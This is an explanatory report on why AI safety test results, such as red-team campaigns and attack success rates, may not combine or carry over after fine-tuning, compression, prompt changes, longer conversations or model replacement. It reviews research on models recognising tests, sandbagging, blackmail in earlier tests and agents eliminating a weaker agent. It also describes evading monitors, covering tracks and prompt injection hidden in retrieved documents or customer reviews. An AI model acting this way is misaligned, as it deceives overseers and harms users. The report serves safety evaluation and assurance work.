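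- While repairing the first fault, the researchers introduced a new one. The scorer looked for two answer words among the model's 50 most likely next words and usually found neither, so it recorded that rewording had exactly zero effect.

Another result was ambiguous even though the software worked. When the researchers swapped the demographic groups in a bias test, Qwen's score did not change. A fair model would get this result, but so would one that was guessing, and Qwen's score of 34% on three-option questions was close to chance.

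Li and colleagues then applied six checks to the ten combinations of model and benchmark, and none earned the label "confirmatory." None could have, because two of the checks were not yet fully implemented, so this result is not evidence against the benchmarks. A single study of two small models cannot show how common such faults are, but it does show that a reader could not have detected these from the final figures. Teams that use the same testing software would also share its faults, so agreement between their results would be weaker evidence than it seems.

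### A worked example with two red teams

Skilled red-teamers adapt each attempt to the model's last answer, so a hundred attempts in one campaign are not a hundred independent trials. Kaur counts the whole campaign as a single trial and gives an example with invented rates, in which a campaign reports a fault in 90% of dangerous systems and, falsely, in 10% of safe ones. A campaign that reports no fault is then nine times as likely with a safe system as with a dangerous one, so it multiplies the odds of safety by 9, which is 3.17 bits of evidence. If dangerous systems responded harmfully to 0.1% of prompts and safe ones to 0.05%, a tester would need about 4,400 fixed prompts without a harmful response to get the same amount of evidence.

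The low false alarm rate is essential. If the campaign also found "faults" in 85% of safe systems, five clean campaigns together would carry only 2.92 bits. An attack success rate covers only the system under test, so it doesn't show how often the campaign raises false alarms. To estimate the 90% detection rate, testers have to run the campaign on a model they know to be dangerous. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their procedures catch them.

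The rest of this example is this report's own arithmetic. Suppose two separate teams attack a system and neither finds a fault. If their errors are independent, both teams will find nothing in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of dangerous systems and 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of safe ones. Two such results therefore multiply the odds that the system is safe by 81.

Suppose that 5% of dangerous systems have a fault that every campaign misses. The teams might all use the same published attacks or the same judge, or the model might detect tests and behave well during them. Each campaign still misses 10% of dangerous systems, so it must miss about 5.3% of the remaining 95%. Both campaigns then miss 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053², or about 5.3%, of all dangerous systems. Safe systems still pass both campaigns 81% of the time, so passing both shifts the odds towards safety by a factor of 0.81/0.053, or about 15.

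| Clean campaigns | Shift towards safety if errors are independent | Shift if every campaign misses the same 5% of dangerous systems |
|---|---|---|
| One | 9 to 1 | 9 to 1 |
| Two | 81 to 1 | 15.4 to 1 |
| Three | 729 to 1 | 14.5 to 1 |

When a shared cause makes the campaigns miss the same dangerous systems, passing a third campaign slightly weakens the evidence that a system is safe. Nearly all the dangerous systems that pass two campaigns cannot be caught by any campaign, so they are certain to pass a third, while a safe system has a 10% chance of failing it through a false alarm.

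Accurate error rates from each team would not show which column of the table applies, because a single campaign has the same rates in both columns. To find out, somebody would have to run both campaigns on the same set of dangerous systems and count how often both missed the danger. The set would have to be large to distinguish a joint miss rate of 1% from one of about 5%.

The shop has the same difficulty with its model and filter. A disguise that confuses the model may confuse the filter for the same reason, so the shop cannot simply multiply the model's attack success rate of 3% by the 5% of attacks that the filter misses and conclude that 0.15% of attacks will succeed. Even if both figures came from the same set of attacks, the true rate could be anywhere between zero and 3%.

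### Safety arguments with two legs

Engineers who assess safety-critical software have studied this problem for decades. Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, analyse an argument that a safety system fails fewer than 1 in 1,000 times it is needed. The argument has two "legs," or separate lines of support. In the testing leg, the software handles several thousand simulated demands without failure, and an oracle (a person or a program) decides whether each response was correct. In the verification leg, engineers prove that the software matches its written specification.

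A wrong oracle can make test results misleading, and a wrong specification can do the same to a proof. The oracle and the specification are often wrong together, since someone who misunderstands what the system should do may make the same mistake in both. Littlewood and Wright represented an expert's beliefs about the tests, the proof and their possible errors as a Bayesian network, a set of linked probabilities, and calculated how much doubt about the claim would remain.

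In one reasonably plausible setting, each leg alone leaves a doubt of 12%, and the two together leave 4.5%. The second leg is worth having because it removes almost two-thirds of the doubt, but multiplying 12% by 12%, as if the legs were independent, would give a doubt of only 1.4%. Littlewood and Wright therefore advise scepticism towards anyone who claims 99% confidence based on two legs that each justify 90%.

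Another of their calculations isolates the effect of a shared mistake. They assume that the specification has a 20% chance of being wrong and, for simplicity, that a proof against a correct specification is infallible. With the same test results and the same proof, the remaining doubt is about 0.02% if the oracle is right in all the cases where the specification is wrong, and 9.8% if it is wrong in all of them.

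A long run of passed tests can even reduce confidence in a claim. In an extreme example, an expert starts out 99.6% confident, sees 17,921 tests without a failure, and ends up only 66.8% confident. The expert had thought the oracle was very unlikely to be faulty, but such a long run is easier to explain if the oracle is missing failures. Littlewood and Wright found cases like this through a computer search, and they take no position on whether real experts hold such beliefs. In red-teaming, the judge plays the oracle's role. If a judge cannot recognise some type of harm, every campaign that relies on it will report no harm of that type.

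### Can confidence in an argument be calculated?

Researchers have proposed general methods for calculating confidence in a whole safety argument from confidence in its parts. The NASA report *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) reviewed twelve of them. Five use Bayesian networks, six use theories that distinguish disbelief from lack of evidence, and one uses weighted averages.

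Most of the proposals came with a worked example that gave a plausible answer, but only two had been assessed empirically. Graydon and Holloway reproduced the examples where they could, then changed the inputs or the argument to see whether the answers remained plausible. They found counterexamples to nine of the twelve methods. A counterexample shows only that a method sometimes gives a bad answer, and failing to find one for the other three doesn't show that they are sound. Graydon and Holloway conclude that the methods need further validation, through controlled experiments or historical studies, before anyone relies on them to decide whether to put a critical system into service.

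Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), who are among the strongest defenders of calculation, accept much of this. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, they no longer recommend their own earlier formulas for general use, because those formulas always gave low confidence in the final conclusion and took almost no account of how the argument worked. The first step in their new method is to determine how the pieces of evidence relate to one another. The table below applies their rules to two pieces of evidence, one justifying 95% confidence and the other 90%.

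| How the two pieces relate | Calculation | Confidence in the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| They support separate steps, all of which must hold, and are independent | Multiply the confidences | 85.5% |
| Each covers a different half of the risk | Take the average | 92.5% |
| The weaker one addresses only doubts that the stronger one already removes | Take the higher figure | 95% |
| They support the same claim independently | Multiply the doubts (5% × 10%) | 99.5% |

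The same two numbers can leave as much as 14.5% doubt or as little as 0.5%, depending on facts that neither number includes. Barrett and colleagues' calculation for seven components, each of which needed 99.3% confidence, belongs in the first row. The hope that a second red team will make up for the first team's weaknesses belongs in the last row.

Bloomfield and Rushby argue that diverse evidence is still valuable if the argument states the assumption of independence as a "side claim" that needs its own support. In their example, testing gives 95% confidence that a program contains no unreachable code (instructions that should never run), and an automated analysis of the program's text gives 90%. Together they give 99.5% if the two methods fail independently. If the assessor is only 90% sure that the methods are diverse and independent enough, the combined confidence is 99.5% multiplied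 by 90%, or about 89.5%.

That is lower than the 95% from testing alone, which cannot be a sensible assessment of the extra evidence. The formula counts neither result when the side claim fails, but an assessor could still rely on the better of the two. Bloomfield and Rushby provide the rule for this, shown in the third row of the table, and suggest trying different assumptions when nobody knows how much the evidence overlaps. For example, two pieces of evidence that each justify 49% confidence give 74% if they are independent. Without that assumption, the figure could be anywhere from 49% to 98%.

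Bloomfield and Rushby maintain that their method is immune to the counterexamples in the NASA report. This assurance supports the method less than the experiments or historical studies that Graydon and Holloway asked for would. But under the method, reviewers check the logic of the argument and try to defeat it before they calculate anything, and the resulting number is not the basis for approval. They calculate partly to see which assumptions the conclusion depends on most. For two clean red-team campaigns, the side claim would be that the teams did not share attacks, judges or software in ways that could make them miss the same faults. Reviewers can investigate that claim, and if it is false, the second campaign may still add some support, but less than another 9 to 1.

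## Why does a result from one stage not carry over to the next?

Even if two red-team campaigns found no failures and their errors were fully independent, the results would still describe the shop's assistant only as it was during testing. By the time customers use it, somebody may have trained the model further, compressed it, rewritten its instructions or given it another tool. An old result supports a claim about the changed assistant only with the extra premise that the change made little difference to what the test measured.

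Let p_old be the attack success rate before a change, and δ the largest rise that the change could cause. Then

p_new ≤ p_old + δ.

The old test measures p_old, the attack success rate before the change, but estimating δ, the increase in that rate after the change, requires knowledge of that type of change or a new test. If δ could be as much as 3 percentage points, a rate of 3% could rise to 6%, which would double the number of successful attacks. Without an upper limit on δ, the old result can't be used to set a useful limit on the new rate.

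### Further fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, usually to adapt it to a task. The shop might fine-tune its model on past conversations with customers. If the shop still relied on the 3% figure afterward, it would be assuming that training on harmless examples leaves a model's refusals intact.

A safety result measured before fine-tuning may not hold afterward, even when the fine-tuning data is harmless. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) credits Qi and colleagues (2023), among others, with the finding that as few as 100 harmless examples can severely degrade a model's safety. Qi and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service as well as an open model, so the risk is not limited to open models. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) measured the effect on two versions of Meta's Llama 3 with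 added safety training. Before fine-tuning, the attack success rate was 0% for both. After full fine-tuning on 100 examples from Alpaca, a public set of ordinary instructions and answers, it was 85.7% for one version and 59.6% for the other. The trend was the same with a second dataset and with Qwen2.5, a model from another developer.

The two versions scored the same before fine-tuning and 26 points apart after it, so the first test could not have predicted how well either would withstand fine-tuning. Checking the models' usefulness would not have revealed the problem either, because two other learned abilities declined much less than safety did.

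Experiments in *DataShield* (2026) suggest that fine-tuning on harmless examples can weaken a model's safety by making it more compliant in general, even though it still recognises harmful requests. Screening the training data for harmful content would miss these examples, so the paper proposes a filter to find those likely to have this effect.

Developers may be able to limit how much safety a model loses in fine-tuning. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports higher attack success rates after researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 and Mistral models on maths problems, sentiment labelling and code. It treats this loss as a form of forgetting and adapts methods from continual learning, which aims to teach a model new things without erasing old ones. A developer that used such a method would have reason to expect a smaller δ, but would still need to measure it.

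### Compression

Quantisation stores a model's numbers with fewer bits, such as 4 instead of 16, so that the model needs less memory. Anyone who applies the original model's test results to the compressed model assumes that the rounding errors are too small to affect its behaviour. They often are, but this depends on the quantisation method, the number of bits and the model.

*Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) cites an audit by Kadadekar in which the refusal rates of some compressed versions differed from those of the originals by up to 57 percentage points. But the difference was never more than 3 points for versions in Q4_K_M, a 4-bit format. For the models in that audit, 3 points is a usable value of δ for refusals.

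An average across models can hide large changes in individual models. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) measured how often small models wrongly refused 250 harmless prompts. The average refusal rate was 18.6% at 16 bits, 19.6% at 8 bits and 19.1% at 4 bits. No change in an individual model was statistically significant at 8 bits, but four changes were at 4 bits.

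| Model | Change in wrongly refused prompts at 4 bits |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | +22.4 points |
| Llama-3.2-1B | +5.2 points |
| SmolLM2-360M | −7.2 points |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | −15.2 points |

The two Qwen models moved in opposite directions despite belonging to the same family, so a test of one would have been a poor guide to the other.

A single model's overall refusal rate can also stay almost the same while its answers to individual requests change. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) examines compression of a model's working memory of the conversation, rather than of the model itself. Mixtral-8x7B refused 120 of 320 harmful requests (37.5%) before compression and 123 (38.4%) with this memory at 4 bits. After compression, it complied with 19 of the 120 requests it had previously refused (15.8%) and refused 22 that it had previously answered. Some of these reversals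 may be chance, since models' answers can vary from run to run. Gemma-2-9B reversed only one of its 233 refusals at 4 bits, but 92% of them at 2 bits.

Testing a compressed model's accuracy does not replace retesting its safety. In *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026), which covers five models, the model that best retained its medical knowledge after 4-bit compression did not retain its refusals of harmful medical requests equally well. The differences between models were larger than any change caused by compression, though, with refusal rates at full precision ranging from 10.2% to 74.9%.

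### New instructions and settings

An attack success rate is measured for a particular configuration φ, which includes the system prompt, the standing instructions that a product builder gives a model. Rewriting the system prompt changes φ, so the old results do not carry over even though the model is the same. For example, a product builder who shortened the prompt by dropping a confirmation policy like OpenAI's could not go on citing a rate of unauthorised transactions measured with the policy in place.

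Other settings can also change how often attacks succeed. Cisco, which sells security software, tested xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast with its reasoning mode off and on, using the same attack prompts and testing software. Reasoning mode lets a model work through a problem before it answers. Attacks that continued over several messages succeeded 88.30% of the time with the mode off and 43.47% with it on. A company that turned reasoning off to get faster replies might think it had changed only the model's speed.

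### Added documents and tools

When people test a model on its own, they usually assume that danger comes from the user's message and that any harm takes the form of text. But once the model can look up documents, a page it retrieves can contain hostile instructions. Gray Swan's attacks on Astra worked this way, and no test that used only customers' messages would have measured them. A model with tools can also cause harm through its actions.

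Tools may also weaken refusals. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) reports that models that handle both images and text more often failed to refuse harmful requests when they had access to tools than when they did not. Adding tools also changes the system prompt, which could have caused the difference, but the effect remained when the researchers varied the prompt's length and format. They used GPT-5.2 as the judge and compared its verdicts on 100 responses with those of human annotators.

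Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta argue in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) that most AI red-teaming tests only the model and misses faults that arise from interactions between models, users and their surroundings. They propose red-teaming the whole system as well, at seven stages from the first idea to retirement. They draw on experience in cybersecurity rather than a controlled comparison, but the shop's repeated €200 refunds on a single order did arise from such an interaction, and testing the model or the refund tool alone would not reveal the fault.

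### Longer conversations

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) says the basic question of a safety evaluation is whether the model did the right thing "given a specific input". That input is one message in a single-prompt test, but in use it is the whole conversation so far, so by the fifth message the model is responding to an input that the test never contained.

In an example from Anthropic, reported by Business Standard, a user gradually presents a romance scam as an attempt to help a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question might look harmless alone, but together they suggest a plan to exploit vulnerable people. Anthropic recommends having a second AI model play the user and adapt to the replies. The tested model fails if it gives an inappropriate response at any point.

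Under this standard, length alone makes a conversation more likely to fail. If each reply had an independent 3% chance of being inappropriate, a seven-reply conversation would fail about 19% of the time (1 − 0.97⁷). The true rate may be higher, because this calculation assumes that the seventh message is no harder to handle than the first, and a user who escalates gradually is trying to make it harder.

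Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, a Cisco report, found that testers could not apply a standard correction to single-prompt scores, because tests with one message and tests with several ranked the models differently. According to the blog post *Single-Prompt Safety Scores Are Measuring the Wrong Thing*, they tested 15 commercial models with roughly 30,000 single prompts and about 7,000 multi-turn attacks. Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning off had strong single-prompt scores but were much more vulnerable to repeated attempts. Multiplying every single-prompt score by the same number would not have corrected for this, because the ranking would have stayed the same.

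A tester can measure the effect of conversation length directly. *CompanionSafe* (2026), a test of AI companions, generates 1,300 new dialogues at each of four lengths (one, three, five and seven turns) and calculates a separate attack success rate for each. But some harms take longer to develop than a seven-turn dialogue. In *Reality Check*, Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) argue that static tests can miss failures that emerge only in deployment or over long periods, such as users relying too heavily on a system. They recommend field testing with real users.

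Anthropic's paper also criticises refusal rates. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports the paper's example of a model that refuses every question about suicide and self-harm. The model would score well on a test that rewards refusals but would fail a person in crisis who needed support or directions to human help. Anthropic therefore recommends measuring both compliance with harmful requests and refusal of harmless ones.

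A result from one stage may not carry over to the next because the right answer can change between them. Suppose a customer tells the shop's AI assistant that a newly bought heater is smoking. The assistant should tell the customer to switch it off and unplug it if that is safe. A developer's test might have counted a refusal to discuss electrical hazards as a success, but in the shop that refusal would be dangerous.

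### Several agents together

Companies increasingly have several AI agents work together under rules about who does what and what happens after a failure. Anyone who relies on separate tests of the agents assumes that agents that behave safely on their own will also behave safely as a group, whatever the rules.

*Institutional Red-Teaming* (Chen, 2026) tested the effect of the rules by changing one rule at a time while keeping the agents and their task the same. Three agents running on the same model each hold some resources and must together contribute enough to reach a target. If they fall short, a rule determines which of them the game eliminates, as a stand-in for consequences such as throttling or shutdown. In one version, the agents hold 1, 5 and 6 units and must contribute 10 in total. The two richer agents could contribute all 10 themselves. But if the rule eliminates the poorest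 agent first, they can also contribute nothing and let it be eliminated.

Chen ran 33,924 games with seven models, five rules and 228 combinations of resources and targets. Changing only the rule moved the average share of agents eliminated by 22 to 58 percentage points, depending on the model.

In one-round games with GPT-5.1, the poorest agent was eliminated in 81% of games when a sentence in the rules named it as the target. When Chen deleted that sentence and left the payoffs alone, the figure fell to 22%. In three-round games without the sentence, it was 65%, because the agents worked out the hidden rule from the first elimination. Deleting the sentence was therefore a much less effective safeguard in three-round games than in one-round games.

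Chen turns the experiment into a procedure for writing a safety case. The owner tests a rule with the deployment's own model and conditions, approves it only if failures stay below a stated limit, and repeats the test after any change to the resources, model, prompt or rule. According to Chen, the owner of a new deployment can reuse the procedure but not the benchmark's numbers.

One warning did hold for all seven models. The rule that targeted the poorest agent was not clearly the safest in any of the 228 combinations, and it led to the elimination of a poorest agent in 30% to 87% of games, depending on the model. This gives a designer good reason to distrust such a rule with an eighth model, although the game is simple and its agents cannot communicate.

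### A replacement from the supplier

When a supplier replaces a model, customers may assume the new version is at least as safe in their product as the old one. Chen's results include two generations of Anthropic's small Haiku model, which played under the same rules.

| Who the game eliminates after a failed round | Claude 3.5 Haiku: average share of agents eliminated | Claude Haiku 4.5: average share of agents eliminated |
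|---|---|---|
| Nobody until the end, then everybody if the group is still short | 0% | 0% |
| A random agent | 18% | 21% |
| The agent that the group votes out | 35% | 47% |
| The poorest agent | 19% | 46% |
| The richest agent | 42% | 58% |

The newer model did worse under four of the five rules. A company that had approved the "poorest agent" rule because of the 19% figure would have been badly wrong about the newer model, though these results do not show that it is less safe in general.

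Developers reason from one generation of models to the next. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) cites the company's experience with earlier models as one reason to think that severe hidden misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) is unlikely in its current ones. The report lists as a limitation that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.

Passing an old test gives only limited reassurance about how a model will behave elsewhere. Anthropic had reported substantial progress on tests in which earlier models resorted to blackmail. Researchers then simulated other deployments in which a failure would plausibly cause harm, and still found concerning behaviour.

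There is also evidence that some safety improvements carry over. In an Anthropic experiment, the company's Claude model acted as a researcher and devised ways to correct ten types of misaligned behaviour in other models. The best methods also worked on tests that Claude had not used during the research, including simulated multi-turn conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But these were training methods that developers had to apply to each larger model, and Anthropic could report that they worked there only because it had tested those models too.

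### When a model recognises the test

Even if nobody changes the system, a test result may not describe its behaviour in use, because the model may recognise that it is being tested. Let r be the share of test cases that it recognises, a its failure rate in those cases and b its failure rate in the rest. The test measures

r × a + (1 − r) × b,

whereas the rate in real use should be closer to b. If a model recognised 40% of the cases and behaved perfectly in all of them, a measured rate of 3% would imply that b is 5%. If it behaved worse when it recognised a test, b would be below 3%. The size and even the direction of the error depend on how recognition affects the model.

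Recent models appear to notice tests more often. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a LessWrong post by cheema (2026), discusses Anthropic's figures for Claude Mythos 5.2. Investigators examined the model's internal workings during automated audits, and an AI judge scored how far awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice. The score reached the threshold in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. The post's main complaint is that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour. The figures therefore give a reader a rough idea of r in the formula, but not of the difference between a and b.

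OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes evidence on that difference. Some models had high rates of "metagaming", which roughly means reasoning about how a test works instead of just doing the task. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases, although one might expect them to behave better in tests. Models that scored better in the test still tended to do better in real use, so the test was useful for comparing models even though it gave the wrong failure rates. Such a test could help the shop choose between two suppliers, but it would not indicate how many wrongful refunds to expect.

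Developers try to make tests harder for models to recognise. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added more realistic settings to the company's tool for auditing models. OpenAI has different models continue the same real conversations, with users' identities removed, but an inconsistent reply from a simulated tool can still reveal the test. OpenAI also warns that a test environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. A developer that reuses last year's test on this year's model may therefore get a less reliable result.

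### Which of the shop's results survive?

Suppose that over a year the supplier compresses the model behind the shop's assistant to 4 bits, the shop adds customers' reviews to the document store, and the supplier then replaces the model with a new version.

| Earlier result | After compression | After adding reviews | After replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model: 3% of 1,000 attacks succeeded | Partial retest | Survives, but only for attacks in customers' messages | Lapses |
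| Filter: blocked 95% of 2,000 altered attack messages | Survives | Survives for customers' messages | Survives |
| Document store: 98% of 400 sampled pages were correct | Survives | Survives for the old pages; lapses for the store as a whole | Survives |
| Refund tool: rejected all 300 requests for more than €200 | Survives | Survives | Partial retest |

For the compressed model, the shop could ask the supplier to run a sample of the original attacks several times on both versions, then count how many went from failing to succeeding and how many from succeeding to failing. The sample could be smaller if the supplier had used a compression format with a good record on similar models. This comparison works only if the supplier announces the change and keeps the old version available.

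Once reviews are added, the system needs a new test as well as a retest. Anyone can write a review, so someone could hide instructions to the assistant in one. The filter screens customers' messages and the assistant's replies, but not the documents the assistant looks up, and none of the four tests covered attacks through those documents.

After the replacement, the 3% was measured on a model that the shop no longer uses. The refund tool will still reject the 300 scripted requests, because its code is the same. But the shop's argument also depended on those requests resembling the ones the assistant would send, and the new model may send different ones. The engineers should record the new model's requests in a trial and test any that their script did not cover. The filter will still block 95% of the same attack messages, but the 5% that it misses will now reach a different model, so any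 earlier estimate of how often the filter and the model fail together no longer applies.

A test of the whole assistant would have been much better evidence for the shop's claim about refunds and customers, but the shop would have had to repeat at least part of it after each of the three changes, because each one altered something the test covered. Results for single components depend on less of the system, so they stay valid longer but support narrower claims.

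## What goes wrong when scattered results are assembled into a safety case?

An argument can fail even when every test result in it is accurate and up to date. In a safety case published in May 2025, Google DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro is unable to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that its developer did not intend. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) examined that argument from outside the company in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. They found that the tests were thoughtful, but that DeepMind had not defined the system or its setting, and that past accidents cast doubt on a central premise.

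### DeepMind's argument

DeepMind's top-level claim is that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned." A developer who can show this does not have to prove that the model's aims are good.

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model needs both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks that level of stealth, or it lacks sufficient situational awareness.

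Stealth is the ability to act without overseers noticing. In DeepMind's account, situational awareness includes knowing about language models and the setting in which one is running, using that knowledge to achieve something, and seeking more of it.

Step 1 is that severe harm requires both stealth and awareness. Step 2 is that the model lacks at least one of them, so it cannot cause severe harm. The logic is valid, and it makes step 2 easier to establish because DeepMind has to show only that one of the two abilities is missing. But the argument works only if severe harm does require both.

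DeepMind supports the first step mainly by comparing the model to an employee. It argues that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging their companies, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill. It cites a consensus among experts for the claim about situational awareness. The second step depends on five tests of stealth and 11 of situational awareness. These tests use proxy tasks, simplified versions of what a scheming model would have to do. Gemini did worse than people on the stealth tasks and mostly failed the awareness tasks.

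### How the reviewers worked

Six people each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, or about four person-months. They had experience in system safety, AI governance, machine learning and testing, though some had never worked on a safety case. They had limited contact with DeepMind. Mary Phuong of DeepMind clarified the top-level claim before they started, and the company had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. The reviewers report no reply to their findings.

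Each reviewer first read the safety case alone to avoid being influenced by the others. The team then checked the case's scope and logic, mapped possible routes to severe harm, weighed the evidence and wrote three "counter-cases," structured arguments that the safety case does not justify its conclusion. They used Assurance 2.0, a method Bloomfield helped create. The reviewers deliberately tried to show that the system was not safe to deploy, because a developer writing its own safety case may look mainly for evidence that confirms it. Their objections are therefore better judged one by one than by how many there are.

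They also called the structure of the argument clear and the tests thoughtful, commended DeepMind for making the tests public, and noted that it was unusually open about some of the reasons to doubt its own case. In their view, the gaps reflect the state of the field and are not unique to DeepMind.

The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on a release or had meant it as research. They listed 14 possible purposes, from supporting a deployment decision to heading off regulation, and chose to judge it by the standard for a deployment decision. If DeepMind intended only to demonstrate a method, many of the missing documents matter much less.

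### What system, where and for how long?

DeepMind did not specify whether the "AI model" in its claim was the language model alone or the model together with its memory, tools, monitors and human overseers. The reviewers had no description of the whole system, so they drew up their own, with 11 components. DeepMind's tests covered only one, the language model. The reviewers argue that the other components could supply abilities the model lacks. For example, memory could let it learn about its surroundings over many sessions, and software that links its actions could combine harmless-looking steps into a harmful sequence.

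The safety case was just as vague about the setting. It covered "internal deployment," which could mean use within Google DeepMind or throughout Google, with its roughly 185,000 employees and products such as Android and Chrome. DeepMind did not say which teams would use the model, what they would use it for or who would supervise it. It also did not define severe harm, so the reviewers adopted their own threshold of more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

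DeepMind set an informal time limit on the argument, expecting it to hold for the model's immediate successors within four months, but gave no measurable condition that would invalidate it sooner. Such a condition matters because the company was presumably also trying to make its models better at planning and at understanding their surroundings. These skills make a product more useful, but they weaken an argument that depends on the model lacking them.

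### The premise about oversight

The reviewers dispute that severe harm requires both stealth and situational awareness. A model with stealth but little situational awareness might find the information it needs in its instructions or in documents that employees give it. A model with situational awareness but little stealth might persuade employees to relax their oversight. If either ability is enough, DeepMind has to show that the model lacks both, and the reviewers recommend that it rewrite the argument to do so.

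Severe harm may not require either ability. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. Neither company had an expert saboteur. The damage occurred because ordinary checks failed to stop a single change from reaching an important system.

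Both cases were accidents, whereas most of DeepMind's paper concerns deliberate scheming. But the paper's top-level claim covers any severe harm. The reviewers understood DeepMind to have worded it broadly on purpose, because it assumed oversight would prevent such harm whether or not the model was scheming. Knight Capital's loss is a weak counterexample because it falls below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold. The CrowdStrike failure is a better one, and a single good counterexample refutes the claim that people under ordinary oversight "cannot" cause severe harm, although it does not show how likely an AI model is to cause it.

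DeepMind had already noted about half of the defeaters on the reviewers' list. For instance, it acknowledged that AI systems can act faster than their overseers, that companies might supervise them less strictly to save money, and that a model might deliberately do badly on a test (sandbagging). DeepMind still judged that its case would hold for the near future, but it did not estimate the risk these doubts left or explain why that risk was acceptable.

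### How much the tests supported

For each of DeepMind's claims about the model's abilities, the reviewers asked whether the test results were more likely if the claim was true than if it was false. This is the comparison behind a likelihood ratio. They used verbal grades instead of publishing numbers because the inputs would have been highly subjective, the tests overlapped, and the main dispute was whether the tests measured the right thing.

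| Claim | Support for the claim about stealth | Support for the claim about situational awareness |
|---|---|---|
| The tasks measure the ability that matters | Moderate | Weak |
| The model does badly on the tasks | Moderate | Moderate |
| The model lacks the ability in real use | Weak | Weak |

The claim in the third row has weaker support than the claim in the second because inferring "the model lacks this ability" from "the model failed these tasks" requires the claim in the first row.

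The number of tests also overstated the amount of evidence. Nine of the 11 tests of situational awareness were variations on one problem, in which the model had to notice that it could not finish a task without changing a configuration file, so the reviewers counted about three distinct tests. A model that understood its situation could still fail the tests because it gave up too soon or used its tools badly.

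The reviewers thought only two of the five stealth tests meaningfully supported DeepMind's claim. In one, the model had to cover its tracks, and in the other, get past a monitor. The reviewers read two others as weak evidence against the claim. In one of those, current models swayed people's decisions 35% to 56% of the time without detection, though this may depend more on persuasion than on stealth.

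More tests of the same kind would not have closed the gap. The reviewers say that systems that could cause severe harm typically need a failure probability of around one in a billion. Even if every trial were independent and realistic, testers would need about three billion trials without a failure to be 95% confident of a rate that low (−ln 0.05/10⁻⁹ ≈ 3 × 10⁹).

### A safety case that starts from the decision

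In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) start with the claim a developer needs to make, then design tests to support it. Their hypothetical developer has an AI assistant that could help people cause some kind of large-scale harm, so the developer cannot argue that the assistant lacks this ability. The developer argues instead that, with safeguards in place, the assistant adds less expected harm than a stated threshold, T.

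The developer gets from test results to an estimate of risk as follows.

1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents what misusers would need.
2. Members of a red team try to get past the safeguards. The developer records how many requests each member gets answered and how long it takes, and grades each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the model without safeguards).
3. The developer adds the time that misusers would lose when it banned their accounts, which a second team measures separately, and fits a curve to the results.
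4. An "uplift model" combines this curve with estimates of how long misusers will keep trying and how likely they are to succeed in that time.
5. The developer subtracts the risk that would exist without the assistant and compares the difference with T.

The shop could use the same method to estimate fraud. Suppose 1,000 people a year try to get refunds they are not owed, and 800 of them will spend ten minutes on it while 200 will spend an hour. The shop's red team finds that it takes 50 minutes to get past the assistant's safeguards. Someone with an hour then has ten minutes left to use the assistant without those safeguards, while someone with only ten minutes does no better than they would with human staff. All figures in the table are invented.

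| Situation | Success rate with ten minutes | Success rate with an hour | Wrongful refunds per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human staff only | 1% | 5% | 18 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 20% | 60% | 280 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 1% | 20% | 48 |

With safeguards, the assistant adds 48 − 18 = 30 wrongful refunds a year. If the shop had set T at 50, it could go ahead. Unlike a 3% attack success rate, the red team's figure of 50 minutes leads directly to a number the shop can compare with its limit.

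The estimate depends on the 50-minute figure, which is probably the weakest part of the argument. Clymer and colleagues assume that red-teamers are more competent on average than individual novice misusers, have comparable resources and are well motivated. But misusers can outnumber the red team and copy one another. If each of 20 red-teamers has a 5% chance of finding a quick way past the safeguards, there is a 36% chance that none of them will (0.95²⁰). If 2,000 less skilled people each have a 0.5% chance, at least one of them is almost certain to succeed. If that person posts the method online and everyone uses it, the shop's safeguards no longer delay anyone by 50 minutes, and the assistant adds 262 wrongful refunds instead of 30.

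Clymer and colleagues expect that safeguards may weaken as more people attack them. Their red team therefore keeps working after release and looks for new methods in the places real misusers would look. The developer has to respond before the estimated risk exceeds T. In effect, they assume that the developer can notice and fix a problem in time, which they provisionally take to mean within one month.

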